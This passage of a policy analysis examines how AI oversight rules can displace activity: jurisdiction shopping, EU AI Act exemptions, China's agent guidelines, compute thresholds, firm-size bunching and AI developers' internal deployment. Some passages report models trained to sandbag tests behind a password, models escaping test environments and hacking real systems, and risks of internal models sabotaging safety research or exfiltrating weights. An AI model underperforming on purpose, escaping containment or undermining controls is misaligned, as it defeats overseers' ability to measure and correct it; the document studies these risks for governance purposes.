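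The ban in Italy lasted four weeks. OpenAI restored ChatGPT on 28 April after meeting the data protection authority's conditions, according to Fortune (2023), and Italians could use it openly again. A short ban that ends in compliance may displace activity only briefly, whereas the truck ban gave companies years to establish themselves elsewhere.

### Playing governments against each other

Lancieri and colleagues describe such episodes as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or strengthen enforcement, such as by extending its law to conduct abroad. Companies can then withdraw from the market, as Google and Meta did in China rather than follow its censorship rules.

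A simplified version shows what the choice depends on. Let V be a company's profit in a market before any regulatory costs, K the cost of complying and P the expected penalty for evasion. A company that cares only about money will choose as follows:

- It complies if K is smaller than both P and V.
- It evades if P is smaller than both K and V.
- It withdraws if V is smaller than both K and P.

Suppose compliance costs €400,000 and the expected penalty for breaking the law is €1 million. A vendor with €2 million in profit complies, while a vendor with €200,000 in profit withdraws. If weak enforcement reduces the expected penalty to €100,000, both stay and break the law. A regulator might then see the lack of departures as a success, even though neither vendor complies.

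Withdrawal need not displace any activity. If the small vendor leaves, its customers may switch to the large one, which complies.

When several countries are involved, companies can exploit the differences between them and, as Lancieri and colleagues put it, effectively pitch one against another. The governor of Arizona's invitation to Uber fits this description, except that the governor was at least as eager for the move as the company. A more recent example from Lancieri and colleagues is President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several federal AI safety measures. They think companies may take it as an invitation to shift operations to the United States.

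*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) argues that governments and companies will have to trade off the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation. If countries tolerate foreign services under lighter rules, companies can take advantage of the gaps. If they insist that every service follow local rules, companies may have to build separate products or leave. The paper considers a single worldwide set of AI rules unlikely in the near future, and expects countries to insist on their own rules where they have most at stake while cooperating elsewhere.

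The account helps identify who might leave and why, but it does not estimate how many will. It also concentrates on companies that sell AI, although the customer's choice of vendor may matter more for an approval rule.

### American states and the federal bills

Moving between American states is easier than moving between countries, and the states' rules differ widely. In June 2019, 21 states had no regulations on testing automated vehicles, according to the NTSB. FreightWaves counts at least 26 that now take a less prescriptive approach than California. State laws on advanced AI also differ, though the main ones apply only to developers above a certain size.

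Congress could reduce the differences between state rules by setting a national minimum or by stopping states from regulating. In 2025 the Senate struck out a provision that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The provision would have ended arbitrage between states by removing the rules that companies might want to escape.

The three major bills before Congress in December 2026 take the other approach. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None has become law. They differ in how much they would require:

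- The **FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The **MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

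Under any of the three federal proposals, a developer could not avoid the federal requirements by moving from California to Texas. But none would override stronger state laws, so companies could still leave a strict state for one that adds nothing to the federal minimum. They could also move abroad, though how much they gained would depend on whether the final law covered foreign models that Americans use.

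These bills deal mainly with the most advanced models and their developers, and would not require the wholesaler to have a person approve each payment. The liability proposal is the most relevant to agents because it concerns what a model does after release. A developer facing liability claims might build in an approval step for every customer, including those in states with no oversight rule.

### Austria's invitation

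Strict rules do not always push companies away. In June 2026 the American government temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. In response, Austria wrote to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, urging the EU to explore hosting the company, according to The News International's *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty* (2026).

Toma (2026) writes in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* that critics had long predicted the AI Act would drive developers away, but Europe's advocates were now presenting its stable, predictable law as a reason to come. A company may well prefer demanding rules it can plan for to lighter ones that a government might change overnight.

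Toma doubts that this is enough. By his figures, the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's computing power for the most advanced AI, and American companies supply around 70% of Europe's cloud market. If Anthropic moved its headquarters to Vienna, it would still depend on chips and data centres that the American government can restrict. A German-language news report, *Österreich will Anthropic in die EU locken* (2026), also called a move unlikely. The American government lifted the restrictions within weeks, which removed the most urgent reason to leave.

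The AI Act would be a weak argument against Anthropic moving to Vienna, because the Act already applies to the products the company sells in the EU, wherever it is based. The move would mainly bring more of Anthropic's own use of AI under the Act.

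## Exempt sectors, reclassified systems and small firms

A company can also escape a rule by changing how the law classifies its agent, without moving its customers, servers or staff. *Red Teaming AI Policy* sorts such responses to the EU's AI Act into three groups. A company can arrange its system to fall outside the Act's scope, claim one of the Act's exemptions, or stay covered but in a category with lighter duties. The paper includes a manoeuvre only if it complies with the letter of the law, goes against the law's purpose and saves the company money.

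All three manoeuvres have precedents in other fields. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar plants that were not legally "genetically modified". Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck, a category with weaker environmental requirements. The paper relied on precedents like these because so few cases had been documented under the AI Act. No court had yet interpreted the Act either, so some of the manoeuvres may not work.

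### A reviewer in name only

The Act defines an AI system partly by its autonomy, or some independence from human involvement, which gives companies a reason to add a person. Suppose the Spanish hotel chain's hiring agent ranks 300 applicants and a recruiter confirms the whole list with one click. The agent's vendor could argue that the software only gives advice and a person makes every decision, so the agent has no autonomy and is not an AI system under the Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* calls this a human "veneer". Because of automation bias, the applicants may be no better protected.

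This argument looks weak under the AI Act. The Act's definition of an AI system lists "recommendations" among the outputs, so software that only advises still seems to be covered.

A nominal reviewer is more likely to help a company get its system into a category with lighter duties. Under Article 6, a system intended for one of the listed high-risk uses can avoid the high-risk duties if it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The provider decides whether its system meets this condition. But the exception never covers systems that profile people, and ranking job applicants almost certainly counts as profiling. An agent that indexes and translates a court's case files is much more likely to qualify. The risk is that a vendor will claim its agent only prepares files when it also suggests rulings.

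Other laws leave companies more room to avoid regulation. In the United States, some legal scholars argue that companies can sometimes avoid medical device rules by having a medical professional review their software's output. Workday, which sells recruitment software, has proposed that AI laws cover a system only if it is a "controlling" factor in an important decision. Under that wording, a recruiter's formal right to disagree might be enough to exempt a hiring agent.

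The same click can therefore affect an estimate in two ways. If it takes the agent outside the law's scope, the rejections count toward the displaced share, d. If the law still covers the agent, the hotel chain appears to comply, but the risk under the rule (r1) stays close to the risk before it (r0). The applicants are treated the same way in both cases, though the first is slightly worse because Article 14's safeguards against automation bias no longer apply.

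Planting 20 obvious errors among the applications and seeing how many the recruiter catches would be more informative than counting reviewers or overruled decisions. The number of reviewers doesn't show whether supervision is real or nominal, and a low rate of overruled decisions may just mean that the agent is good.

### Research, open source and intended purpose

The AI Act exempts systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, and the exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research. A vendor could install its hiring agent in ten hotels, call the project a study of recruitment, and claim the exemption while the agent rejects real applicants.

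That claim would be hard to defend. A separate exemption covers testing before a product's launch but expressly excludes tests in real-world conditions, so legislators evidently did not want live trials to escape the Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* describes a less conspicuous possibility, in which a company labels work as research knowing that some of the resulting data or models will probably end up in its products. The finished products still come under the Act, so the company mainly avoids scrutiny during development.

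Releasing an agent as open source is even less useful for escaping Article 14. The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but not if they are high-risk, so publishing the hiring agent's code would not remove the duty to make human oversight of the agent possible. Providers of open general-purpose models are exempt from some duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

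The third group of manoeuvres, aiming for a lighter category, seems more practical for agents. The duties for general-purpose models are lighter than those for high-risk systems. A vendor can sell a general office assistant and mention reading job applications as one of its many uses, or leave recruitment out of the product's stated purpose. If the hotel chain uses the assistant to screen applicants, it may take on the provider's duties, because a customer who changes a system's intended purpose to a high-risk one legally becomes its provider.

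The duties then pass to a hotel chain that did not build the agent and may not know it has become a provider. If the chain ignores them, it breaks the law, so strictly speaking the rules have not displaced anything. But an estimate that covers only lawful exits would still miss the agent's unsupervised rejections.

Meng, in *Innovation & Regulation as Inseparable Objectives*, reports that some vendors in China have terms that treat the user as the legal principal and the AI agent as the user's representative, which makes the user liable for whatever the agent does. These terms do not change which regulations apply, but they show that vendors have started to use contracts to decide who is liable for an agent before legislators have done so.

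Customers can also avoid a provider's duties through how they adapt a system. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Retraining the model on the company's own data might count as a substantial modification, while giving it detailed written instructions might not, even if the agent behaves the same way. Companies often adapt agents through instructions anyway, so many could avoid these duties without trying to.

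### How China divides agents by sector

A rule based on sectors can treat the same software differently depending on who uses it. On 8 May 2026 three Chinese government bodies, including the internet regulator, issued Implementation Opinions on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full English translation. The Opinions call for clear boundaries between three levels of decision authority:

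- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that the agent may make if the user authorises them
- decisions that the agent may make on its own

Users should have the right to know what the agent decides on its own, and they should have the final say. But the Opinions do not specify which decisions belong to each of the three levels, so it is unclear whether the wholesaler's agent could pay a supplier without asking.

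The Opinions also divide agents by where people use them. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the internet regulator and the sector's authority are to decide which uses are allowed and apply measures such as registration, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk uses, such as everyday entertainment and office work, companies assess their own compliance and report information, while platforms and industry bodies set most of the rules.

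The text supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, which is the closest it comes to listing the sensitive sectors. Some commentators add finance, which is not one of the four.

The wholesaler's payment agent would probably get the lighter treatment. The Opinions mention bill payment alongside online shopping and office work as everyday uses to promote, while their passage on financial services deals with credit checks, fraud and money laundering. A vendor could reasonably present a payment agent as office software, even though an error can send money to the wrong account. If regulators required testing only for agents that banks supply, the vendor would have a reason to sell directly to wholesalers.

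The official text of the Opinions sets no start date and no penalties, and much of it consists of plans to "explore", "encourage" or "support" something. Its measures for sensitive sectors are to follow existing laws and standards. The text therefore does not support the claim in *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework* (Nair, 2026) that the Opinions are a binding regulation that took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) presents them as a way to carry out the government's "AI+" policy, which aims for agents and similar products to reach an adoption rate of over 70% by 2027.

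Other sources support this. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the document "guidelines". *Cyberspace Administration issued implementation opinions on standardised application and innovative development*, an entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, records only that the government adopted it on 8 May. Legal 500's guide for lawyers, *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, calls it a policy document and states that China has no dedicated rules for agents yet. Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that the 15 July date belongs to separate rules on humanlike AI.

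The Opinions are therefore a policy document, and a company does not break the law merely by ignoring their three levels. Companies may still follow them because they expect binding rules. Meng thinks the Opinions matter more in practice than their legal form suggests, and sees them as a basis for enforcement. Existing Chinese laws on personal data, algorithms and AI-generated content already apply to agents.

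Industry bodies have begun to add detail to the lighter part of the scheme. In July 2026 the China Internet Association released a pact on how agents should protect personal information, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, issued a broader convention, led by a research institute under the industry ministry. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures, which range from stronger security to faster adoption of agents in manufacturing and commerce. None specifically requires a person to approve an agent's actions.

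The binding rules on humanlike AI give a better idea of how companies respond to categories. They cover services that simulate a person and offer continuous emotional interaction, but not customer service or learning assistants. Providers must also submit a safety assessment when a service grows past a threshold such as one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Shortly before the rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable custom humanlike agents in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen.

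On those two platforms, at least, the companies stopped an activity instead of relabelling it. A smaller developer might instead present a virtual companion as a language tutor, or run several apps with 90,000 active users each. Splitting users across apps would avoid only the size-based assessment, since the duties to protect children and disclose that the service is AI also apply to small services.

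Another Chinese rule depends directly on how autonomous a system is. Under measures on ethics review in force since March 2026, outside experts must review highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health. The developer of a hospital agent could add a doctor's signature and argue that the system is no longer highly autonomous. This produces the supervision the rule was meant to encourage if the doctor examines each case, but if the doctor signs everything without checking, the hospital has an unsupervised agent that no outside expert has reviewed.

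### Thresholds for AI developers

Numerical thresholds leave less room for argument than words such as "autonomous" or "sensitive". The main ones in AI law are based on a developer's revenue and the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report when releasing the model; report critical safety incidents |
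| | The same, and annual revenue above $500 million | Also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission; evaluate and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |

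None of these duties requires a person to approve an agent's actions. The wholesaler's agent could pay invoices unchecked whether its model was trained with 10^24 operations or 10^27. The thresholds are relevant here because legislators may copy them into oversight rules.

The thresholds are partly protected against avoidance. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer gains nothing by splitting itself into subsidiaries. It also counts the operations used in later fine-tuning as well as in the original training. In the EU, a model above 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below that line.

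*Red Teaming AI Policy* describes three ways developers might still stay below a computation threshold. They could build smaller models that perform as well as larger ones. They could use distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. Or they could spread training over many devices, some of them inaccessible, so that the total computation is hard to measure.

Models may fall below a regulatory threshold for training compute even if their developers aren't trying to avoid it. Computation is expensive, so developers have good reason to look for training methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations.

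A fixed threshold therefore covers less over time. Suppose developers need only a third as many operations each year to reach the same capability. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take about 6.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.2 × 10^25 the year after. It would fall below the American threshold within a year but stay above the European one for two years, with no loss of capability.

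Developers would adopt more efficient training methods even if no threshold existed, so this is not displacement. The result for the public is much the same, because a capable model still falls outside the rule. Tighter rules against avoidance might help if developers were deliberately staying below the threshold, but when efficiency is the cause, legislators have to lower the threshold or replace it.

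Outsiders would also struggle to tell the two causes apart. The usual test is to look for an unusual number of models just below a threshold, but this requires accurate figures for each model. Developers often keep these figures private, so researchers have to rely on estimates, and an error could place a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

Legislators could instead set a capability threshold, but developers also influence measurements of capability. They might publish only the tests on which a model does poorly, or train it to underperform. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites an experiment by van der Weij and colleagues, who trained GPT-4 and Claude models to perform at different levels on a test depending on whether the prompt contained a password. Volkswagen similarly designed its diesel cars to reduce emissions only when they detected a test.

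### Firms that stay small

Companies sometimes limit their growth to avoid regulation. The best evidence comes from France in the 1990s and 2000s, when many labour laws applied only to firms with at least 50 employees. Those firms had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other things.

In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007. They found too many firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50, a pattern known as bunching. Without laws that take effect at 50 employees, the number of firms should decline smoothly as size increases.

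They used the size of this distortion to infer what the laws cost. In their model, better managers run larger firms. A manager whose firm would otherwise have slightly more than 50 employees can either grow and bear the cost of the laws, or stop at 49 and give up the profit from extra workers. The higher the cost, the further past 50 a firm would have to grow before that growth was worthwhile, and the wider the gap above the threshold. The pattern in France implied a cost equal to a 2.3% tax on labour.

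The economists estimated the resulting loss at 3.4% of France's GDP. Much of it came from lower employment, because wages did not fall enough to offset the cost of the laws. With fully flexible wages, the loss would have been 1.3%. These figures leave out whatever workers gained from the laws, so they do not show that France would be better off without the laws.

American securities law provides a second case. Many disclosure and governance rules apply once a listed company's public float, the value of its shares held by outside investors, passes a threshold. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found companies bunching below several thresholds introduced between 1992 and 2012. They estimated that the rules cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value.

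Ewens and colleagues found that higher regulatory costs explained only a small part of the large decline in the number of listed US companies, which critics often blamed on regulation. The costs did more to discourage private companies from listing than to make listed ones leave. Companies' behaviour at a threshold can thus be strong evidence that they dislike a rule and still be little help in estimating how much activity the rule has moved.

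However, the effect on each company that stays small can be large. A French firm that would have had 55 employees but stops at 49 gives up only six jobs, yet the laws at the threshold cover none of its workers. If an oversight rule used the same threshold, and agents did the same amount of work per employee, 11% of the firm's agent activity would stop and 89% would continue outside the rule. The firm's leakage rate would also be 89%, because none of its activity would comply.

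The displaced share for the whole economy depends on how many firms are close enough to the threshold to make this choice. Let T be the revenue at which a law begins to apply, R the revenue a firm would have without the law, m its profit on each extra dollar of revenue, and K the yearly cost of complying. The firm gains by holding its revenue down to T if

m(R − T) < K

Suppose a developer makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue, and complying with the additional duties above California's $500 million revenue threshold costs $2 million a year. Staying below the threshold pays only if the developer's revenue would otherwise have been under $510 million. A developer whose revenue doubles every year would grow from $500 million to $510 million in about ten days. Few AI developers are therefore likely to limit their growth to avoid these duties.

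The wholesaler would have little reason to stay small either. If an approval law exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees, a wholesaler with 55 would have to let six people go to save most of one person's working day. It could more easily hire a bookkeeping firm with 12 employees to run the payment agent. If the exemption depended on the size of the firm operating the agent, the bookkeeper could pay invoices without approval for dozens of larger clients. No firm would have shrunk or limited its growth, so a study looking for firms bunched just below 50 employees would not detect the avoidance.

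### What a size exemption buys

Legislators exempt small firms mainly because some compliance costs don't depend on a firm's size. By the upper estimate, complying with the AI Act would cost €400,000 for an AI system, which is 0.08% of a year's sales for a company with €500 million in revenue but 40% for a start-up with €1 million. Without an exemption, small firms may give up useful products, as many small American banks did after the Dodd-Frank Act. Exempting small firms also gives regulators more time to supervise the firms that run the most agents.

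This reasoning is weaker when the burden rises with use. A firm that pays 20 invoices a day would spend 20 minutes on approvals, while the wholesaler would spend nearly seven hours, so the smaller firm's burden is already lighter. An exemption is easier to justify for duties such as writing a safety framework or hiring an outside tester, which may cost a small firm almost as much as a large one.

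Legislators can also reduce small firms' costs without exempting them. Article 14 of the AI Act requires small companies, like large ones, to make their high-risk systems open to human oversight, but the Act lets small companies use simpler technical documentation and sets lower maximum fines for them. A firm that grows past the limit for this treatment has more paperwork and faces larger fines, but no new oversight requirement, so it has less reason to stay small than it would under an exemption.

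The drawbacks of a full exemption are that risk remains in small firms and activity moves to them. Suppose that small firms make 20% of all agent payments, the risk per unit is again 10 without approval and 4 with it, and all large firms comply. If the law covered small firms too, half of their payments would comply and the other half would stop. Total risk would be 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, compared with 10 before the law.

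With an exemption, small firms carry on as before and total risk is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2. The exemption prevents a tenth of all agent payments from stopping but adds 1.6 units of risk. If large firms then hand a tenth of their payments to exempt bookkeepers, total risk rises to 0.72 × 4 + 0.28 × 10 = 5.68.

Displacement accounts for only 0.48 of the 2.08 units of risk that the exemption adds. The other 1.6 units come from payments that the law never covered, so an estimate of the displaced share leaves them out.

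## Use inside companies

A law that applies when a company sells or releases an AI system may not cover systems the company keeps for itself. This gap matters most for AI developers, which run their newest models before customers can. It also matters for a wholesaler that builds its own payment agent, and for clerks who use tools their employer has banned.

### What AI developers run in-house

Internal deployment means using an AI system only within the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how these systems differ from the ones customers use. Customers reach a model through an interface that limits what the model can do and records its use. An internal agent may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Some employees can also rewrite the agent's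 instructions or give it new tools.

Internal systems may also have fewer safeguards. Developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests, but for research they use "helpful-only" versions, which try to comply with any request. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used a helpful-only version to test how much its Claude Mythos Preview model could help with virology. A model that refused the questions would have made the test useless.

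Developers can defend looser safeguards by saying that they know their employees and control the computers. But an agent with access to more valuable systems can do more damage. Delaney and colleagues warn that an internal model, or an employee misusing one, could sabotage safety research, tamper with the next model's training or copy a model's parameters out of the company.

Agents used inside a company may also cause harm outside it. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that in the summer of 2026, models from several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, escaped internal test environments and in some cases hacked into real-world systems. One incident involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026)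 argues that testing the final version of a model shortly before release could not have caught this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An estimate should therefore not assume that r2, the risk outside a rule, is low for agents used only inside the company.

Outsiders also have little chance of noticing these agents. When a developer releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors study it, but none of this happens with an internal model. Anthropic's employees had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, 42 days before the company announced the model on 7 April.

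### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper examined how laws and one federal bill treated internal deployment as of January 2026, and found three recurring gaps. The laws often don't make clear whether they cover internal use. Developers assess their systems at set times or when they judge that something important has changed, although internal systems can change every day. Authorities do not know which internal systems exist or what they can do.

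| Law or bill | Coverage of internal use | When the developer must reassess | What authorities receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | Probably covered if the developer puts a system into service for its own use in the EU | When the developer judges that a change is material | A general description of safety processes, and reports of serious incidents |
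| California's SB 53 | Covered for large developers | Every quarter, and after changes that meet the developer's own criteria | Confidential summaries, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Covered for large developers whose models have a link to New York | As in California | Confidential summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a register of developers |
| Proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Some duties arguably apply, but the prohibition covers only release | Before release | Code, training data and model parameters, on request |

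None of these laws generally requires a person to approve an internal agent's actions, but an approval law that used their definitions would have the same gaps.

California and New York law define "deploying" a model as making it available to someone outside the company, so a developer's public report is due only at release. Large developers must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and review their safeguards before they use a model "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so a developer could apply the word to a coding assistant that 2,000 employees use every day but not to a single agent that redesigns the company's training process, or the reverse.

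The reporting schedule allows a lot of unreported use. Delaney and colleagues point out that developers may report every three months or on "another reasonable schedule". Even with quarterly reports, the 42 days between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement could fall between two reports. A developer might also assess an agent in January, then retrain it and give it new tools throughout February. If each change counts as minor under the developer's own criteria, the developer doesn't have to disclose any of them until the next summary. That summary doesn't have to include the underlying test results, and the laws give officials no independent way to check it.

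Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the federal bill in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced models to give the Department of Energy their code and other materials on request, and would prohibit them from deploying a model if they did not comply. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a company could refuse and keep using its model internally. The department would also have to know about a company before it could request anything. New York's register helps with that, though it lists developers but not the systems they run.

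Among the newer federal proposals, the SAFE AI Act, with its government evaluators, deals with this problem most directly.

### Does the AI Act cover a developer's own use?

The AI Act does not clearly state whether it covers internal deployment. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out the arguments on both sides.

The Act arguably covers internal use. It applies to providers that put an AI system into service in the EU, and Article 3 defines this to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives its staff in Paris an internal coding agent therefore seems to be covered. An organisation in the EU that uses such an agent also seems to be covered, because the definition of a deployer does not exclude companies that use their own systems. If the agent runs in California and only its results go to the Paris office, the Act's rule on outputs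 might still apply.

General-purpose models are harder to classify, because Article 2 refers only to placing them on the market, not to putting them into service. Under Recital 97, however, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Most useful agents combine a model with tools and permissions, so they would meet this condition. Pistillo also argues that excluding general-purpose models would produce an odd result, since the Act would cover less capable internal systems but not the most powerful ones.

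There are three main arguments against coverage:

- **Internal processes.** Recital 97 also exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that summarises meetings might qualify. An agent that helps build the next commercial model probably would not.
- **Scientific research.** The Act's research exemption could cover some internal systems. Pistillo contrasts scientific research with research aimed at products, and looks to EU chemicals law for help in drawing the line. A small model that researchers train to misbehave, so that they can study it under controlled conditions, probably qualifies. An agent that makes commercial training more efficient does not. But a discovery from basic research may later improve a product, so the line is blurred.
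- **Development before use.** The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system enters service. A developer could describe months of everyday use by employees as testing. Pistillo reads the exemption as ending once the company deploys the system, even if only internally.

The case for coverage seems stronger for an agent that does real work for employees in the EU. However, because of the words "in the Union", an American developer could avoid coverage by keeping its European staff off a new agent until release while its San Francisco staff used it.

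Even if the EU AI Act covers a developer's own use of an agent, it does not necessarily require human oversight, because Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. An agent that ranks the developer's job applicants is high-risk, but one that writes training code generally is not, so a regulator could have no power under Article 14 to require that someone be able to stop the coding agent.

### Do rules push use inside?

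Kwon and Casper warn that if oversight concentrates on released systems, developers may keep their most capable systems internal. They offer no data on whether this has happened, and developers have strong reasons to keep models internal even if no law encourages it.

Safety testing is one reason companies use models internally before releasing them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in March 2023, when none of these laws was in force. In early 2026, the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones, according to Pistillo, citing the nonprofit evaluator METR. These few figures do not suggest that the new laws have lengthened the wait, and they do not measure how much employees used the models before release.

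Another reason is commercial, since an agent that speeds up AI research is worth more to a company if its competitors do not have it. Delaney and colleagues expect that this may make companies more reluctant to release such models. By comparison, the public report that SB 53 requires at release is a small burden, and a company would be unlikely to give up a model's revenue to avoid it. A law that required government approval before release, as Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would, could have a much larger effect.

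Mythos Preview shows why counting internal models is a poor way to measure displacement. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general release because, it said, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic's employees could therefore do things with the model that most customers could not. No oversight law caused this difference, so the displaced share was zero, however much the employees used the model.

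Anthropic's later decisions are more informative because they affected both release and internal use. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by the company's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposed legislation and announced voluntary steps in the same direction. Johnson quotes two decisions the company had already made. It had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and delayed full internal deployment of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

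Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). The delay in that headline is a separate measure that concerns training. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the training delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

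A pause on releases can increase internal use if internal use is not also restricted. Employees can use the new model while customers cannot, and the company can give its researchers the computing capacity that customers would have used. If a law imposed the pause, the resulting increase in unsupervised internal work would count as displacement. The 14-day wait limits this increase only for work on developing future models, and Anthropic could end the experiment at any time. For Mythos Preview, the wait would have taken up a third of the 42 days before the announcement.

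These steps also show that the prospect of a law can reduce internal use. Amodei presents them as a start on complying with the proposed legislation, which would include "speed limits" on AI systems that improve their successors. But Anthropic wants such a law, so its behaviour is a poor guide to how a company that opposes one would respond.

A better test would compare how developers split their computing capacity between customers and internal work before and after a release law. If the law caused displacement, internal work would increase more than it would have without the law. Companies have figures on this split but seldom publish them.

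### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators can reduce the information gap, depending on what they are allowed to see and publish. METR has reviewed Anthropic's work under two different arrangements. Under one, used for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's staff saw only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything.

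According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic began in October 2026 to give six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, and it has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. Anthropic can still remove confidential details. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to publish its main conclusions about risk.

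METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Without METR's access, outsiders would have had little basis for questioning Anthropic's judgement, and they still cannot check most of the evidence themselves.

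OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November 2026 it named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company. Among other things, the team will examine whether models deployed internally try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

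EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo has said OpenAI narrowed its pilot, which may prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to accept them, but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access.

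The pilots suggest that outsiders can inspect internal systems without making a company's secrets public. The evaluators study the agents but do not approve their actions, so the pilots do not provide the oversight that an approval law would require. The pilots' findings may also be unrepresentative, because Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered and a developer with more to hide could refuse.

### Companies that build their own agents

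An ordinary company can also deploy an agent internally. If the payments law applied only to vendors, the wholesaler could have its own staff build an agent from a general-purpose model and some code, and no vendor would have to add an approval step.

Building an agent in-house would be worthwhile if the extra yearly cost of building and maintaining it were less than the cost of approving payments. If the wholesaler spends €40,000 a year approving 400 invoices a day, and its own agent costs €15,000 a year more than a bought one, it saves €25,000 a year by building. A firm with 20 invoices a day would spend only €2,000 a year on approvals, so it would keep the vendor's product.

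Exemptions for small firms move activity towards small operators, but building agents in-house is most attractive to firms with many payments. If a tenth of firms built their own agents, they might account for half of all payments. A survey that counted firms would then greatly understate the share of payments that had moved to a less-regulated setting.

Vendors might encourage the practice by selling the parts of an agent and leaving customers to connect them. Whether that worked would depend on how the law defined a vendor.

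The AI Act is harder to escape this way. If the Spanish hotel chain built its own hiring agent, it would put a high-risk system into service for its own use. It would then have the duties of both a provider and a deployer, including those under Article 14.

### Staff who use banned tools

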